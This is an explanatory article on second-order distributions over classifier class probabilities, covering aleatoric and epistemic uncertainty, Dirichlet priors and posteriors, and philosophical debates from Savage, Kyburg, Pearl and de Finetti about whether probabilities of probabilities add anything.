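# Second-order distributions over class probabilities: how classifiers represent what they do not know

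## Labels, class probabilities and distributions over class probabilities

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a set of blood tests, to one of a fixed list of classes. A probabilistic classifier instead outputs a probability for each class. A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over the possible vectors of class probabilities. Its width expresses how much uncertainty about those probabilities remains, given the learning algorithm and its training data.

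A second-order distribution can come from counts of past outcomes, a Bayesian classifier, an ensemble of classifiers, or a single network trained to produce one. The next steps are to separate its uncertainty into a part that more data could remove and a part that would remain, and to test whether the distribution is trustworthy.

### Three levels

The lowest level is the label, the class that somebody observes or writes down, such as "cat". The next level up is the first-order distribution, a vector of class probabilities θ = (θ₁, …, θ_K) that has one entry for each of the K classes and sums to one.

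For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had 2,571 online workers sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. The workers made 511,400 judgments, about 51 for each image. Each judgment is a label, and the share of votes each class receives for an image gives an estimate of its class probabilities, θ. Most training sets keep only one label per image. Peterson and colleagues point out that one label is a faithful summary only if every other class has probability zero. This isn't true of pictures near the border between two categories.

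Even 51 votes do not determine θ exactly. Suppose 34 people voted "cat" and 17 voted "dog". The estimated probability of "cat" is then two thirds, with a standard error of about 0.07, so another 51 people could easily give 0.60 or 0.73. Several vectors θ remain plausible, some more than others. The third level, the second-order distribution Q, is a distribution over these vectors. A classifier's task is usually harder, because it must estimate θ for an image that nobody has voted on, using other images that have one label each.

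### The simplex

The set of all possible vectors θ is called the probability simplex. With two classes, θ₂ = 1 − θ₁, so one number determines θ and the simplex is a line segment. Class 1 is certain at one end and class 2 at the other; at the midpoint, each has probability ½.

With three classes, the simplex is a filled triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one class: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The probability of a class rises towards its corner and is zero on the opposite edge. The midpoint of the edge between classes 1 and 2 is (½, ½, 0), which makes those two classes equally likely and rules out the third. The centre of the triangle is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). With four classes the simplex is a solid tetrahedron, and with K classes it is a figure of K − 1 dimensions that behaves in the same way.

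An ordinary probabilistic classifier marks one point on this figure for each input. A second-order predictor maps each input x to a distribution Q over the figure, which gives more weight to regions where the vectors are more plausible. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) gives this definition in its general form, where Q can have any shape and can be very different for different inputs.

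Averaging θ under Q gives the mean prediction:

θ̄ = E_Q[θ] = ∫ θ dQ(θ)

The mean prediction θ̄ is again a single point on the simplex. If we repeatedly draw a vector θ from Q and then draw a label with the probabilities in θ, class k appears with long-run frequency θ̄_k. Someone who believed Q and had to bet on one label would therefore need only the mean prediction. The rest of Q matters for how far the mean prediction might be from the true θ. For two classes, *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) measures this by the variance of the class probability around its mean, whatever method produced Q.

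### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the learner knew the true class probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is the learner's uncertainty about those probabilities, which more data or a better model could reduce. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label from both sources.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may give each answer probability ½ in both cases, but can look the word up in a dictionary, whereas no amount of study would reveal how the coin will land. They also borrow Kull and Flach's example of a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from little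 data.

Aleatoric uncertainty depends on where θ lies on the simplex, and epistemic uncertainty on how well the learner can locate it. Aleatoric uncertainty is zero when the true θ is at a corner and greatest when it is at the centre, where even a learner that knows θ exactly is as unsure of the label as it can be. The calibration paper *JUCAL* (2026) treats each point as a hypothetical aleatoric uncertainty, and the distribution over the points as the epistemic uncertainty about which hypothesis holds.

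All of this depends on which features the classifier receives, because θ is the probability of each class given those features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap along a single measurement, so that even the best classifier can give only probabilities in the region of overlap. Adding a second measurement separates the classes, which moves the true θ for the same objects to the corners and removes the aleatoric uncertainty. But a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise. The CIFAR10 votes show the same dependence on features. The animal in the blurred picture was definitely either a cat or a dog, and Peterson and colleagues chose low-resolution images partly because people make few errors on sharp ones.

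The choice of model class (the set of classifiers the learner may consider) matters just as much. In another of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, a learner knows that the positive cases lie inside some rectangle and the negative ones outside it. If the rectangle's sides must be parallel to the axes, the rectangles that fit the data differ on the label of only one of three new points. If the rectangle may be tilted, they differ on all three. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference in epistemic uncertainty comes from the prior assumption about the rectangle.

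Engineers arrived at a similar view earlier. In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The label therefore depends partly on the modeller's plans. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts this view for many practical problems but argues that it has limits in fundamental physics, where some randomness is part of the theory and no richer model would remove it. This objection matters little for a classifier of photographs or medical records, where nearly all of the apparent randomness comes from information the features leave out.

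Some researchers would go further and abandon the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the literature uses each term for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data and a model's current estimate of the uncertainty that no further data would remove, and these can differ. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* also finds popular definitions that contradict each other. The criticism is fair, but tying both terms to θ, for a stated set of features, removes much of the ambiguity, though not all.

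The model class may also not contain the truth. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore split epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, which is doubt about which candidate in the class is best, and model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether that candidate is any good. Approximation uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, while they regard model uncertainty as very difficult to capture. Most methods for producing Q represent only approximation uncertainty, so with a badly chosen model class and plenty of data, Q can become very narrow around the wrong point.

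### The Dirichlet distribution

To calculate with Q one needs a formula for it, and the standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, Dir(α). It has one positive parameter α_k for each class, and its density at the point θ is

p(θ) = Γ(α₀) / [Γ(α₁) · … · Γ(α_K)] × θ₁^(α₁ − 1) · … · θ_K^(α_K − 1)

where α₀ = α₁ + … + α_K is the total concentration. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and the fraction in front only makes the total probability equal one. The exponents determine the shape. If every α_k equals 1, all the exponents are zero and the density is flat over the whole simplex. A parameter above 1 pushes the density away from the edge where that class has probability zero, and a parameter below 1 piles it up against that edge. For two classes the Dirichlet distribution is the Beta distribution on a line segment.

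Its mean and variance are easy to compute. Writing m for the mean probability of class k,

m = α_k / α₀  and  Var(θ_k) = m(1 − m) / (α₀ + 1)

The mean depends only on the ratios between the parameters. Multiplying them all by 100 leaves the mean unchanged but makes the distribution roughly ten times narrower, unless α₀ was very small to begin with.

Dir(2, 2, 2) and Dir(200, 200, 200) both have a mean of ⅓ for each class, but they represent very different states of knowledge. In the first, α₀ is 6, so the variance is (⅓ × ⅔)/7 ≈ 0.032 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. In the second, α₀ is 600, so the variance is (⅓ × ⅔)/601 ≈ 0.00037 and the standard deviation is about 0.02. Under Dir(2, 2, 2), there is a 56% chance that one of the three classes is more probable than the other two combined. Under Dir(200, 200, 200), that chance is negligible, because a class's probability would have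 to be more than eight standard deviations above its mean.

The Dirichlet distribution is convenient but inflexible. For K classes it has K parameters, and fixing the mean leaves only one free number, α₀, to set the width for every class at once. No Dirichlet distribution can describe a learner that knows class 1 has probability one half but has no idea how the other half divides between classes 2 and 3. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, mention mixtures of Dirichlets and the logistic-normal distribution as alternatives, but choose the plain Dirichlet because its formulas are tractable. Most later work on networks that output Q directly also uses the plain Dirichlet.

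### What the shapes mean

Malinin and Gales also described three shapes that are now the usual way to interpret a second-order distribution: narrow at a corner of the simplex, narrow at its centre, and spread over the whole simplex. The table adds two intermediate shapes and gives a Dirichlet distribution for each of the five, with its mean prediction and the standard deviation of the first class's probability.

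| Shape of Q | Example | Mean prediction | Standard deviation of θ₁ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, at a corner | Dir(96, 2, 2) | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | Almost certainly class 1, on good evidence |
| Narrow, at the middle of an edge | Dir(98, 98, 4) | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.04 | A known toss-up between classes 1 and 2 |
| Narrow, at the centre | Dir(200, 200, 200) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.02 | A known toss-up among all three |
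| Wide, leaning to a corner | Dir(4, 1, 1) | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.18 | Probably class 1, on thin evidence |
| Flat | Dir(1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.24 | No information about θ |

This interpretation has spread beyond machine learning. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), for instance, identifies epistemic uncertainty with a flat distribution on the simplex and aleatoric uncertainty with a distribution sharply peaked at its centre.

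A flat Q indicates high epistemic uncertainty but leaves the aleatoric uncertainty unknown, not necessarily low. The true θ might be at a corner, where the label is certain, or at the centre, where the label is as uncertain as it can be. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) observe in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that, with two classes, a learner in this position can say only that the aleatoric uncertainty lies between its minimum and its maximum.

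Malinin and Gales wanted the flat shape for inputs unlike anything in the training data, and they called the doubt about such inputs distributional uncertainty. Under the definitions above it still counts as epistemic, because it is a lack of knowledge about θ.

In *Prior and Posterior Networks*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) trained a network on real measurements of petal length and width to output a Dirichlet distribution over the probabilities of three iris species. For comparison, they also trained an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. For a flower where *versicolor* and *virginica* overlap, the Dirichlet network put its density between the corners for those two species, and most of the ensemble's predictions fell there too. For a made-up flower far from all the data, the Dirichlet network returned a nearly flat distribution, while the ensemble's predictions were more scattered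 than before but still favoured *setosa* and *versicolor*.

The flat answer looks better, but these are a few hand-picked points on a small dataset, and nobody knows the true θ for a made-up flower. Ulmer and colleagues call the textbook shapes idealised. Standard neural network training does not encourage these shapes, so most of the methods in their survey differ mainly in the extra terms and data their designers add to produce them.

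## Why one probability vector cannot separate two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose an ordinary classifier outputs the vector (½, ½) for some input. It may have learned from thousands of similar cases that the two classes are equally common, or it may have learned nothing useful about this input. Both situations can produce the same vector because many second-order distributions have the same mean prediction.

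### One mean, many distributions

If a vector θ̄ is not a corner of the simplex, different second-order distributions Q can have it as their mean. One puts all its mass at θ̄. A learner with this Q knows the class probabilities exactly, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero and all its uncertainty about the label is aleatoric. Another puts all its mass on the corners, with weight θ̄_k on the corner for class k. A learner with this Q is sure that the features determine the label but doesn't know which label it is, so all its uncertainty is epistemic.

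Any quantity that depends only on the mean prediction has the same value for both learners. Examples are the highest class probability, the gap between the two highest, and the entropy (a standard measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over the classes). Such a quantity cannot measure epistemic uncertainty, because one learner has none and the other has plenty. It cannot measure aleatoric uncertainty either, because the learners differ in that too.

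Wimmer and colleagues criticize entropy as a measure of total uncertainty because it depends on the second-order distribution Q only through its mean. Sale and colleagues trace the problem to training, which picks one hypothesis and discards others that might have explained the data. The output of the chosen hypothesis therefore "cannot, by design" represent epistemic uncertainty.

The argument does not hold at the corners, because a mean of exactly (1, 0, 0) forces all of Q onto that corner. A mean close to a corner also limits how far Q can spread. With two classes and a mean of 0.99, for example, the standard deviation of θ₁ is at most about 0.1. A high class probability would therefore be reassuring if it were the mean of a Q that accounted for everything the learner did not know, but the output of a single trained network is not guaranteed to be such a mean. Hüllermeier and Waegeman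 show two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet confidently mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83% and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

Other information, such as the distance between an input and the training data, may still help assess epistemic uncertainty, but nobody can recover that distance from the output vector.

### Three distributions with a mean of one half

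With two classes, positive and negative, let θ be the probability of a positive label. Three second-order distributions over θ, each with mean ½, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty.

The first has all its mass at ½, like a learner's belief about an ordinary coin. The second is uniform between 0 and 1, a common though disputed way to represent complete ignorance about θ. The third has half its mass at 0 and half at 1. It could represent a belief about a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, or about the meaning of "kichwa" for somebody who speaks no Swahili.

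All three give a positive label a probability of ½. They come apart as soon as there are two labels for the same input. If θ is known and the labels are independent given θ, the chance that they agree is θ² + (1 − θ)². Averaging this over a Q with mean ½ and variance v gives

P(two labels agree) = ½ + 2v

The variances of the three distributions are 0, 1/12 and ¼, so the chances of agreement are ½, ⅔ and 1.

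The same numbers answer a question about learning. After one positive label, Bayes' rule multiplies the density of Q at each θ by θ, because larger values of θ made that label more likely. The probability that the next label is positive becomes E[θ²]/E[θ], which is again ½ + 2v when the mean is ½. (For other means, the chance of agreement and the updated prediction generally differ.)

| Q | First label positive | Two labels agree | Next label positive, after one positive | Ten positives in a row |
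|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mass at ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0.001 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | ½ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 0.09 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ |

One label removes all of the third learner's uncertainty but does not change the first learner's belief. If the third learner then saw a negative label, to which it had given probability zero, Bayes' rule would not define an updated belief.

Both labels must belong to the same input. If they come from different inputs, and the learner's beliefs about the two values of θ are independent, the labels agree with probability ½ in all three cases. A dataset with one label per image therefore contains little direct evidence about the spread of Q, so some methods train on pairs of labels.

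### The objection that a probability of a probability is only a probability

Second-order probabilities are much older than neural networks, and so are doubts about whether they achieve anything. *Higher Order Probabilities*, a 1987 workshop paper by the philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013), describes why people want them. Somebody may be almost certain that a coin has a probability of ½ of landing heads. The same person may put the probability that a woman in a blue suit will choose a blue tie at 0.8, but be no more than 50% confident in that figure. New evidence would change the second judgement more easily than the first.

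The statistician Leonard Savage had discussed this feeling in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. For Savage, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and the rules of probability help the person find inconsistencies. In one example, somebody considers all 32 outcomes of five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks that four or five heads are more likely than heads on the first two tosses. These beliefs conflict because equal probabilities give 6/32 for four or five heads and 8/32 for heads on the first two. Most people would keep the belief about the 32 outcomes, since they feel surer of it. Savage complained that the theory had no way to express this difference between "sure" and "unsure".

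Savage thought that second-order probabilities, the seemingly obvious remedy, faced insurmountable difficulties. Max Woodbury raised the first one. If an event's probability is uncertain, averaging over its possible values gives a composite probability for the event. This composite is an ordinary probability, and it does the job meant for the second-order probabilities. Savage also worried that if a probability needs a second-order probability, the second-order probability seems to need a third-order one, and so on without end.

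The composite probability is the mean prediction θ̄, and for a single bet Woodbury was right that nothing else matters. Let U(a, y) be the utility of act a if the label turns out to be y. Then the expected utility of the act is

∫ Σ_y θ_y U(a, y) dQ(θ) = Σ_y θ̄_y U(a, y)

The two sides are equal because the sum is linear in θ, so averaging over θ first makes no difference. Kyburg uses the same calculation for a bet on the tenth roll of a die that may be loaded. The bettor may have detailed beliefs about the loading, but because the payoff depends on one roll, those beliefs matter only through the probability they imply for that roll. Kyburg adds that a cunning opponent could exploit anyone whose betting odds differed from the average.

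In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, from the same 1987 workshop, the computer scientist Judea Pearl agrees about the single bet. If he had to bet on the next toss of a suspect coin and had no idea which way it might be biased, he would bet as though it were fair.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent who has to decide now, but they point out that agents can often refuse or delay. Refusal alone does not answer the objection, because abstaining for a fixed reward is one more act in the formula above, and the mean of Q is still enough to choose the best act. Suppose a classifier earns 1 point for a correct label, 0 for a wrong one and 0.6 for abstaining. Its best guess earns ½ on average under all three distributions, so it should abstain under all three. The rest of Q matters when the classifier passes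 the case to somebody who can find out more.

### Where the mean stops being enough

The formula applies only when the payoff depends on a single label and the person chooses before seeing any labels.

Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if two labels for the same input agree. Its expected payout is 50 cents if θ is known to be ½, about 67 cents if θ is uniformly distributed, and a dollar if θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A buyer should refuse the ticket in the first case and take it in the other two, although the mean of θ is ½ in all three. The expected payout depends on the average of θ² + (1 − θ)², which the mean of θ does not determine because the expression is not linear in θ.

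Decisions about gathering data also depend on Q. Suppose a person wins $100 for guessing a label correctly. With no further information, a guess earns $50 on average under all three distributions. If the person first sees another label for the same input and copies it, the guess earns an average of $50, $67 or $100, respectively. Seeing that label is therefore worth $0, about $17 or $50, so the mean alone does not determine whether it is worth paying $10 for.

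Pearl takes a medical version from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient referred to a specialist clinic may have a 10% chance of gastric cancer, based on the clinic's past cases. The specialist may not want to act on that figure before asking many questions, because the first few answers could change it a lot. If the probability is still 10% after the questions, it may be reasonable to go ahead with an endoscopy, because further questions would hardly change the figure.

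Pearl then imagines a patient who refuses to answer anything. Further questioning will not change the 10%, yet the specialist is no more confident in it than before. So a wide Q makes gathering data worthwhile only if some observation would narrow it with acceptable effort or expense.

### Learning and the joint distribution

Savage was looking for a way to represent how firmly a person holds a belief. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Hugh Mellor argued in 1980 that second-order probabilities provide one. According to Kyburg, they held that these probabilities represent psychological facts that first-order probabilities do not, and can help describe how beliefs change.

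Skyrms applied the idea to Richard Jeffrey's rule for evidence that makes a proposition more or less probable without making it certain. A glimpse of cloth by candlelight might raise the probability that it is green from 0.3 to 0.7. To find the new probability of any other proposition, Jeffrey's rule takes its old probabilities given "green" and given "not green" and averages them with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Skyrms derived the rule from conditions on second-order probabilities. One condition is that once a person knows a proposition a is true, learning what the probability of a was does not change the probability of another proposition b.

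Kyburg objects that this condition suits only some problems. It is reasonable when known statistics fix the probability of b given a, but unreasonable when the person is trying to find out that probability. Repeated labels show the problem if θ is treated as the probability of a. Under the uniform Q, after one positive label, the next label has a ⅔ probability of being positive. If the learner also finds out that θ is 0.9, that probability becomes 0.9. The derivation therefore does not apply to a learner that is estimating θ from labels, although Bayes' rule does.

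In *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, first published in 1986, the logician Haim Gaifman (2016) defends the subject on different grounds, arguing that knowledge of probabilities seems to be the basic kind of knowledge that experimental science now provides. In Gaifman's formal system, "the probability of A lies between 0.4 and 0.6" is an event that can have its own probability. A linking rule sets one's degree of belief in A, given that the probability of A is x, to x. Averaging over the possible values of x then gives Woodbury's composite probability. Kyburg concedes that systems like this have consistent models, so second-order probabilities are at least a coherent idea.

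Kyburg argues that second-order probabilities are unnecessary. One can put θ and the label y into a single joint distribution, where the weight of each pair (θ, y) is the weight of θ under Q multiplied by θ_y. Ordinary probability theory then covers everything, and Kyburg concludes that they "have nothing to contribute conceptually".

Kyburg's argument is mathematically correct, but it is not a reason to abandon Q. The joint distribution of θ and the label contains Q, and summing over the label recovers it. Replacing Q with the joint distribution therefore loses no information, whereas replacing it with the mean prediction loses the spread. Kyburg also notes that looking only at the separate distributions of θ and the label may lose information. His paper is a good argument against inventing a special calculus for second-order probabilities, but it gives no reason to keep only the mean.

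Pearl argues that a good first-order model already contains the spread of the second-order distribution. In one example, a coin from a dishonest gambler has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads with probability 0.6, and a 10% chance of doing so with probability 0.4. The probability of heads then has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of about 0.04. For an ordinary coin, the chance of tampering is negligible, so the distribution is much narrower.

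Pearl's football example, taken from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, works the same way. Whether a team wins depends on whether its star player is suspended, whether the field is dry and whether the players get a bonus. Pearl assigns a probability to each of these conditions, and a probability of winning between 0.4 and 0.7 to each combination. The overall probability of a win is 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.08. After news that the star will play and a forecast that favours a wet field, the probability rises to 0.56 and the standard deviation falls to 0.06.

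Pearl presents this as a case against second-order probabilities, but the calculation produces what others call a second-order distribution, so the disagreement is about notation. The examples still expose a difficulty, because the distribution depends on which contingencies one includes. Suppose somebody hides a bell that rings if and only if a fair coin lands heads. Given the state of the bell, the probability of heads is 0 or 1. Including the bell among the contingencies would turn a narrow distribution at ½ into one with half its mass at each end, even though hearing about the bell would not make anyone less confident that the coin is fair.

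Pearl's solution is to leave out consequences of the event. De Finetti had already warned that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any distribution without changing the overall probability. For a classifier, fixing the features first prevents this, because Q then describes uncertainty about the class probabilities given only those features. By this standard, the gastric cancer example is a little misleading. If the clinic's records are good, the probability of cancer given only a referral may be known to be very close to 10%. The specialist's questions add features, and the wide distribution is over the probability of cancer after those questions are answered.

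### Does the regress ever stop?

For labels at a single input, Savage's regress stops at the second level. Suppose a learner gives probability ½ to each of two second-order distributions. One has all its mass at ½, and the other has half at 0 and half at 1. The chance that two labels agree is then the average of ½ and 1, which is ¾. A single second-order distribution Q with half its mass at ½ and a quarter at each end also gives ¾, and it assigns the same probability as the three-level belief to every sequence of labels.

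The reason is the linearity that made the mean sufficient for a single bet. Given θ, a particular sequence of h positive and t negative labels has probability θ^h (1 − θ)^t. Its probability under Q is the average of this expression over θ. That average is linear in Q, so uncertainty over several candidates for Q has the same effect as one averaged Q. But the expression is not linear in θ when there is more than one label, so we cannot replace Q with its mean in the same way.

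A third level is useful when it connects different inputs. If many coins come from one mint, and the mint may make them biased, tossing one coin gives information about the others. The learner then needs a joint distribution over the biases of all the coins, and uncertainty about the mint is a natural way to build it. This third level describes the mint itself, so it doesn't start an endless series of levels.

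### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

De Finetti rejected the view, implicit so far, that θ is a real quantity the learner is trying to discover. Joseph Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* describes him as a founder of the subjective school, who held that probabilities are coherent degrees of expectation and that no objective interpretation of probability makes sense. On this view, a second-order distribution cannot be a belief about an unknown objective probability, but de Finetti's theorem gives it another meaning.

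The theorem concerns beliefs about sequences of labels. Such beliefs are exchangeable if the probability of a sequence depends only on how many positive and negative labels it contains, not on their order. For example, positive-positive-negative must be as probable as negative-positive-positive. Exchangeable labels need not be independent, since a run of positives can still raise the probability that the next label is positive.

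If the beliefs are exchangeable and extend consistently to sequences of any length, then there is exactly one distribution Q on the interval from 0 to 1 such that

P(a given sequence with h positives and t negatives) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t dQ(θ)

The person's beliefs are the same as those of somebody who thinks the labels are independent given an unknown θ, and whose uncertainty about θ is described by Q. The same result holds for more than two classes, with Q a distribution on the simplex.

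Wolfgang Schwarz sketches a proof in *De Finetti's Gambit* (2025). Suppose the first n labels are the start of a much longer sequence of N labels, and that the share of positives in the long sequence is known to be r. Because order makes no difference, the first n labels are like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, of which rN are white. When N is large, drawing with replacement gives almost the same probabilities. If half the balls are white, the chance that the first two are both white is 0.222 for an urn of ten balls and 0.24975 for an urn of a thousand, against 0.25 with replacement. As N grows, the labels approach independent draws with probability r. The person does not actually know r, so the last step is to average over their beliefs about it, which approach Q as N grows.

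If the sequence cannot be extended, there may be no Q that represents the beliefs. Suppose we draw both balls from an urn that holds one white and one black. White-black and black-white each have probability ½, so the beliefs are exchangeable, but the two draws never match. No Q can represent this, because under a Q with mean ½ and variance v, the draws match with probability ½ + 2v, which is at least ½.

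If a person with exchangeable beliefs thinks that, for every number n of future labels, all counts of positives from 0 to n are equally probable, then the theorem implies that their Q is uniform, even if they have never thought of an unknown θ. Savage translates other statements in the same way. "I do not know the probability of heads, but I am sure it is at most one half" becomes the belief that, for every n, the probability of n heads in a row is at most 1/2ⁿ.

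Savage rejected second-order probabilities as a general measure of how sure a person is, but he accepted the distribution Q in de Finetti's theorem. These positions are consistent because Q in the theorem summarises a person's ordinary probabilities for sequences, so it adds no information to them. The mean prediction is the summary for sequences of length one.

### What Q is about if there are no objective chances

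On de Finetti's view, Q describes how a person expects labels to turn out over many exchangeable cases, without assuming that a hidden chance produces them. As Savage explains, the person's distribution for the average of a large number of future observations is approximately Q. If Q is narrow and centered at ½, the person expects about half of a long series of labels to be positive, whereas if Q has half its mass at each end, the person expects nearly all of them to be positive or nearly all to be negative.

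Schwarz distinguishes two ways to take this. A strict follower of de Finetti denies that chances exist and treats "the probability that θ is above 0.6" as shorthand for a fact about Q. On a milder view, which builds on what Skyrms called a pragmatic reduction of chance, people have genuine beliefs about chance, but these are explained by their beliefs about outcomes. To make sense of statements that mention both chances and outcomes, Schwarz extends the person's beliefs to a joint distribution over θ and the labels, which is mathematically the same as Kyburg's construction.

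Either version can seem too subjective. Schwarz imagines two scientists who have seen the same data but started from very different beliefs, so that one puts the half-life of radium-227 at 42 seconds and the other at 42 years. The second scientist seems simply wrong. Subjectivists usually reply that people with different starting beliefs tend to converge as they see the same evidence. Schwarz goes further and would call some starting beliefs irrational, which gives up part of de Finetti's subjectivism. That concession seems reasonable, because convergence helps little when data are scarce, which is also when Q is widest.

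The realist alternatives also have problems. If a chance were the relative frequency in the actual tosses, then, as Schwarz points out, nobody could toss a fair coin an odd number of times. If chances were basic physical quantities, it would be unclear why coins have them, since coin tosses do not look physically fundamental. Labels are an even less promising case, because a chance of "cat" appears only when we consider all the photographs that share certain features.

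For a classifier, the interpretation of θ that assumes the least is the share of each class in a long series of cases with the same features, or among the answers of many annotators looking at the same image. Q describes the learner's uncertainty about those shares. This interpretation does not require objective chances, but it does require the cases to be exchangeable. If annotators become less careful during the day, or a disease becomes more common during a study, the order of the labels carries information and no single Q represents the learner's beliefs. Most photographs have only one label, so Q also depends on assumptions about which images are alike.

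## Computing the distribution from observed class counts

If many people have labelled the same input, as with the CIFAR10 images, Bayes' rule gives the second-order distribution exactly. The learner needs a prior, which is its distribution over θ before it sees any labels. Updating the prior on the labels gives the posterior, which is Q.

### From prior to posterior

Suppose the prior is Dir(α), and class k then appears n_k times among n labels for one input. If the labels are independent given θ, a particular sequence with these counts has probability θ₁^(n₁) · … · θ_K^(n_K). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by this probability. Leaving out constants, the result is

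θ₁^(α₁ − 1) · … · θ_K^(α_K − 1) × θ₁^(n₁) · … · θ_K^(n_K) = θ₁^(α₁ + n₁ − 1) · … · θ_K^(α_K + n_K − 1)

The right-hand side is again a Dirichlet density, with n_k added to each parameter α_k, so the posterior is Dir(α + n), where n is the list of counts. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family.

The probability that the next label is class k is the posterior mean of θ_k:

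P(next label is k) = (α_k + n_k) / (α₀ + n)

With two classes and a uniform prior, the probability of another positive label is (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. After one positive label it gives ⅔, the same value the uniform distribution gave in the previous section.

### Why the parameters behave like counts

In both formulas α_k and n_k appear only as a sum, so the prior has the same effect as α_k earlier labels of class k, which is why the α_k are called pseudo-counts. The predictive rule is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share of class k, with weights α₀ and n. A prior with α₀ = 2 therefore has the same weight as two observed labels.

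Some textbooks, such as *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023), instead treat Dir(α) as equivalent to α_k − 1 virtual observations of each class k, because those are the exponents in the density. A uniform prior then counts as no observations rather than one per class. Both conventions give the same posterior. With a uniform prior, the posterior peaks at the observed class proportions, but its mean is closer to equal probabilities. The α_k − 1 convention is awkward when α_k is below 1, because the number of virtual observations is then negative.

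Each new label raises the total concentration by one, so the posterior narrows in the long run, but a surprising label can widen it temporarily. Four positive labels turn a uniform prior into Beta(5, 1), which has a standard deviation of 0.14. A negative fifth label raises the standard deviation to 0.16.

### How much the prior matters

For two classes, the main alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which adds half a label to each class where the uniform prior adds one. The table compares the two priors on a small and a large sample, each with three quarters of its labels positive.

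| Labels | Prior | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 positive out of 4 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 3 positive out of 4 | Beta(½, ½) | Beta(3.5, 1.5) | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 300 positive out of 400 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(301, 101) | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 300 positive out of 400 | Beta(½, ½) | Beta(300.5, 100.5) | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The two means differ by 0.03 with four labels, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and by 0.0006 with 400 labels, about 3% of a standard deviation. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard deviation only in proportion to 1/√n, so the choice of prior soon matters little compared with the remaining uncertainty. *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (2014) reports the same pattern for four Dirichlet priors. The posterior means vary somewhat at a sample size of 50, and the variation vanishes as the sample grows.

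The choice of prior still matters for classes that have never appeared. If all 400 labels are positive, the probability of a negative label is 1/402 under the uniform prior and 0.5/401 under the Jeffreys prior. Both are tiny, but the first is about twice the second, and will remain so however many positive labels are added. This difference matters if the negative label marks a rare disease and missing it would do serious harm.

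### Reasons for choosing a prior

Laplace defended the uniform prior by a principle of indifference, that somebody with no reason to favour any value of θ should treat them all alike. The result depends on which quantity the principle is applied to. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a cube, where a uniform distribution for the side length does not produce a uniform distribution for the volume. The same happens with labels. If θ is uniform, it has an even chance of being below ½, so θ², the probability of two positive labels, has an even chance of being below ¼. If θ² were uniform instead, that chance would be one quarter.

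The Jeffreys prior avoids this. Its density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish a parameter value from its neighbours. For one binary label the Fisher information is 1/[θ(1 − θ)], so the prior is Beta(½, ½). Applying the same rule to θ² or to the odds θ/(1 − θ) gives the same beliefs. Another approach is to use a "reference" prior, chosen to have the least influence on the posterior. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) explains that this approach also adds ½ to each of the two counts when a single class probability is of interest.

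So the case for the Jeffreys prior is good with two classes, but it weakens as the number of classes grows. An example is the CIFAR10 image described earlier, which received 34 votes for "cat", 17 for "dog", and none for the other eight categories.

| Prior | Added to each class | Mean for "cat" | Mean for the eight other classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Jeffreys | ½ | 0.62 | 0.07 |
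| Perks | 1/K = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
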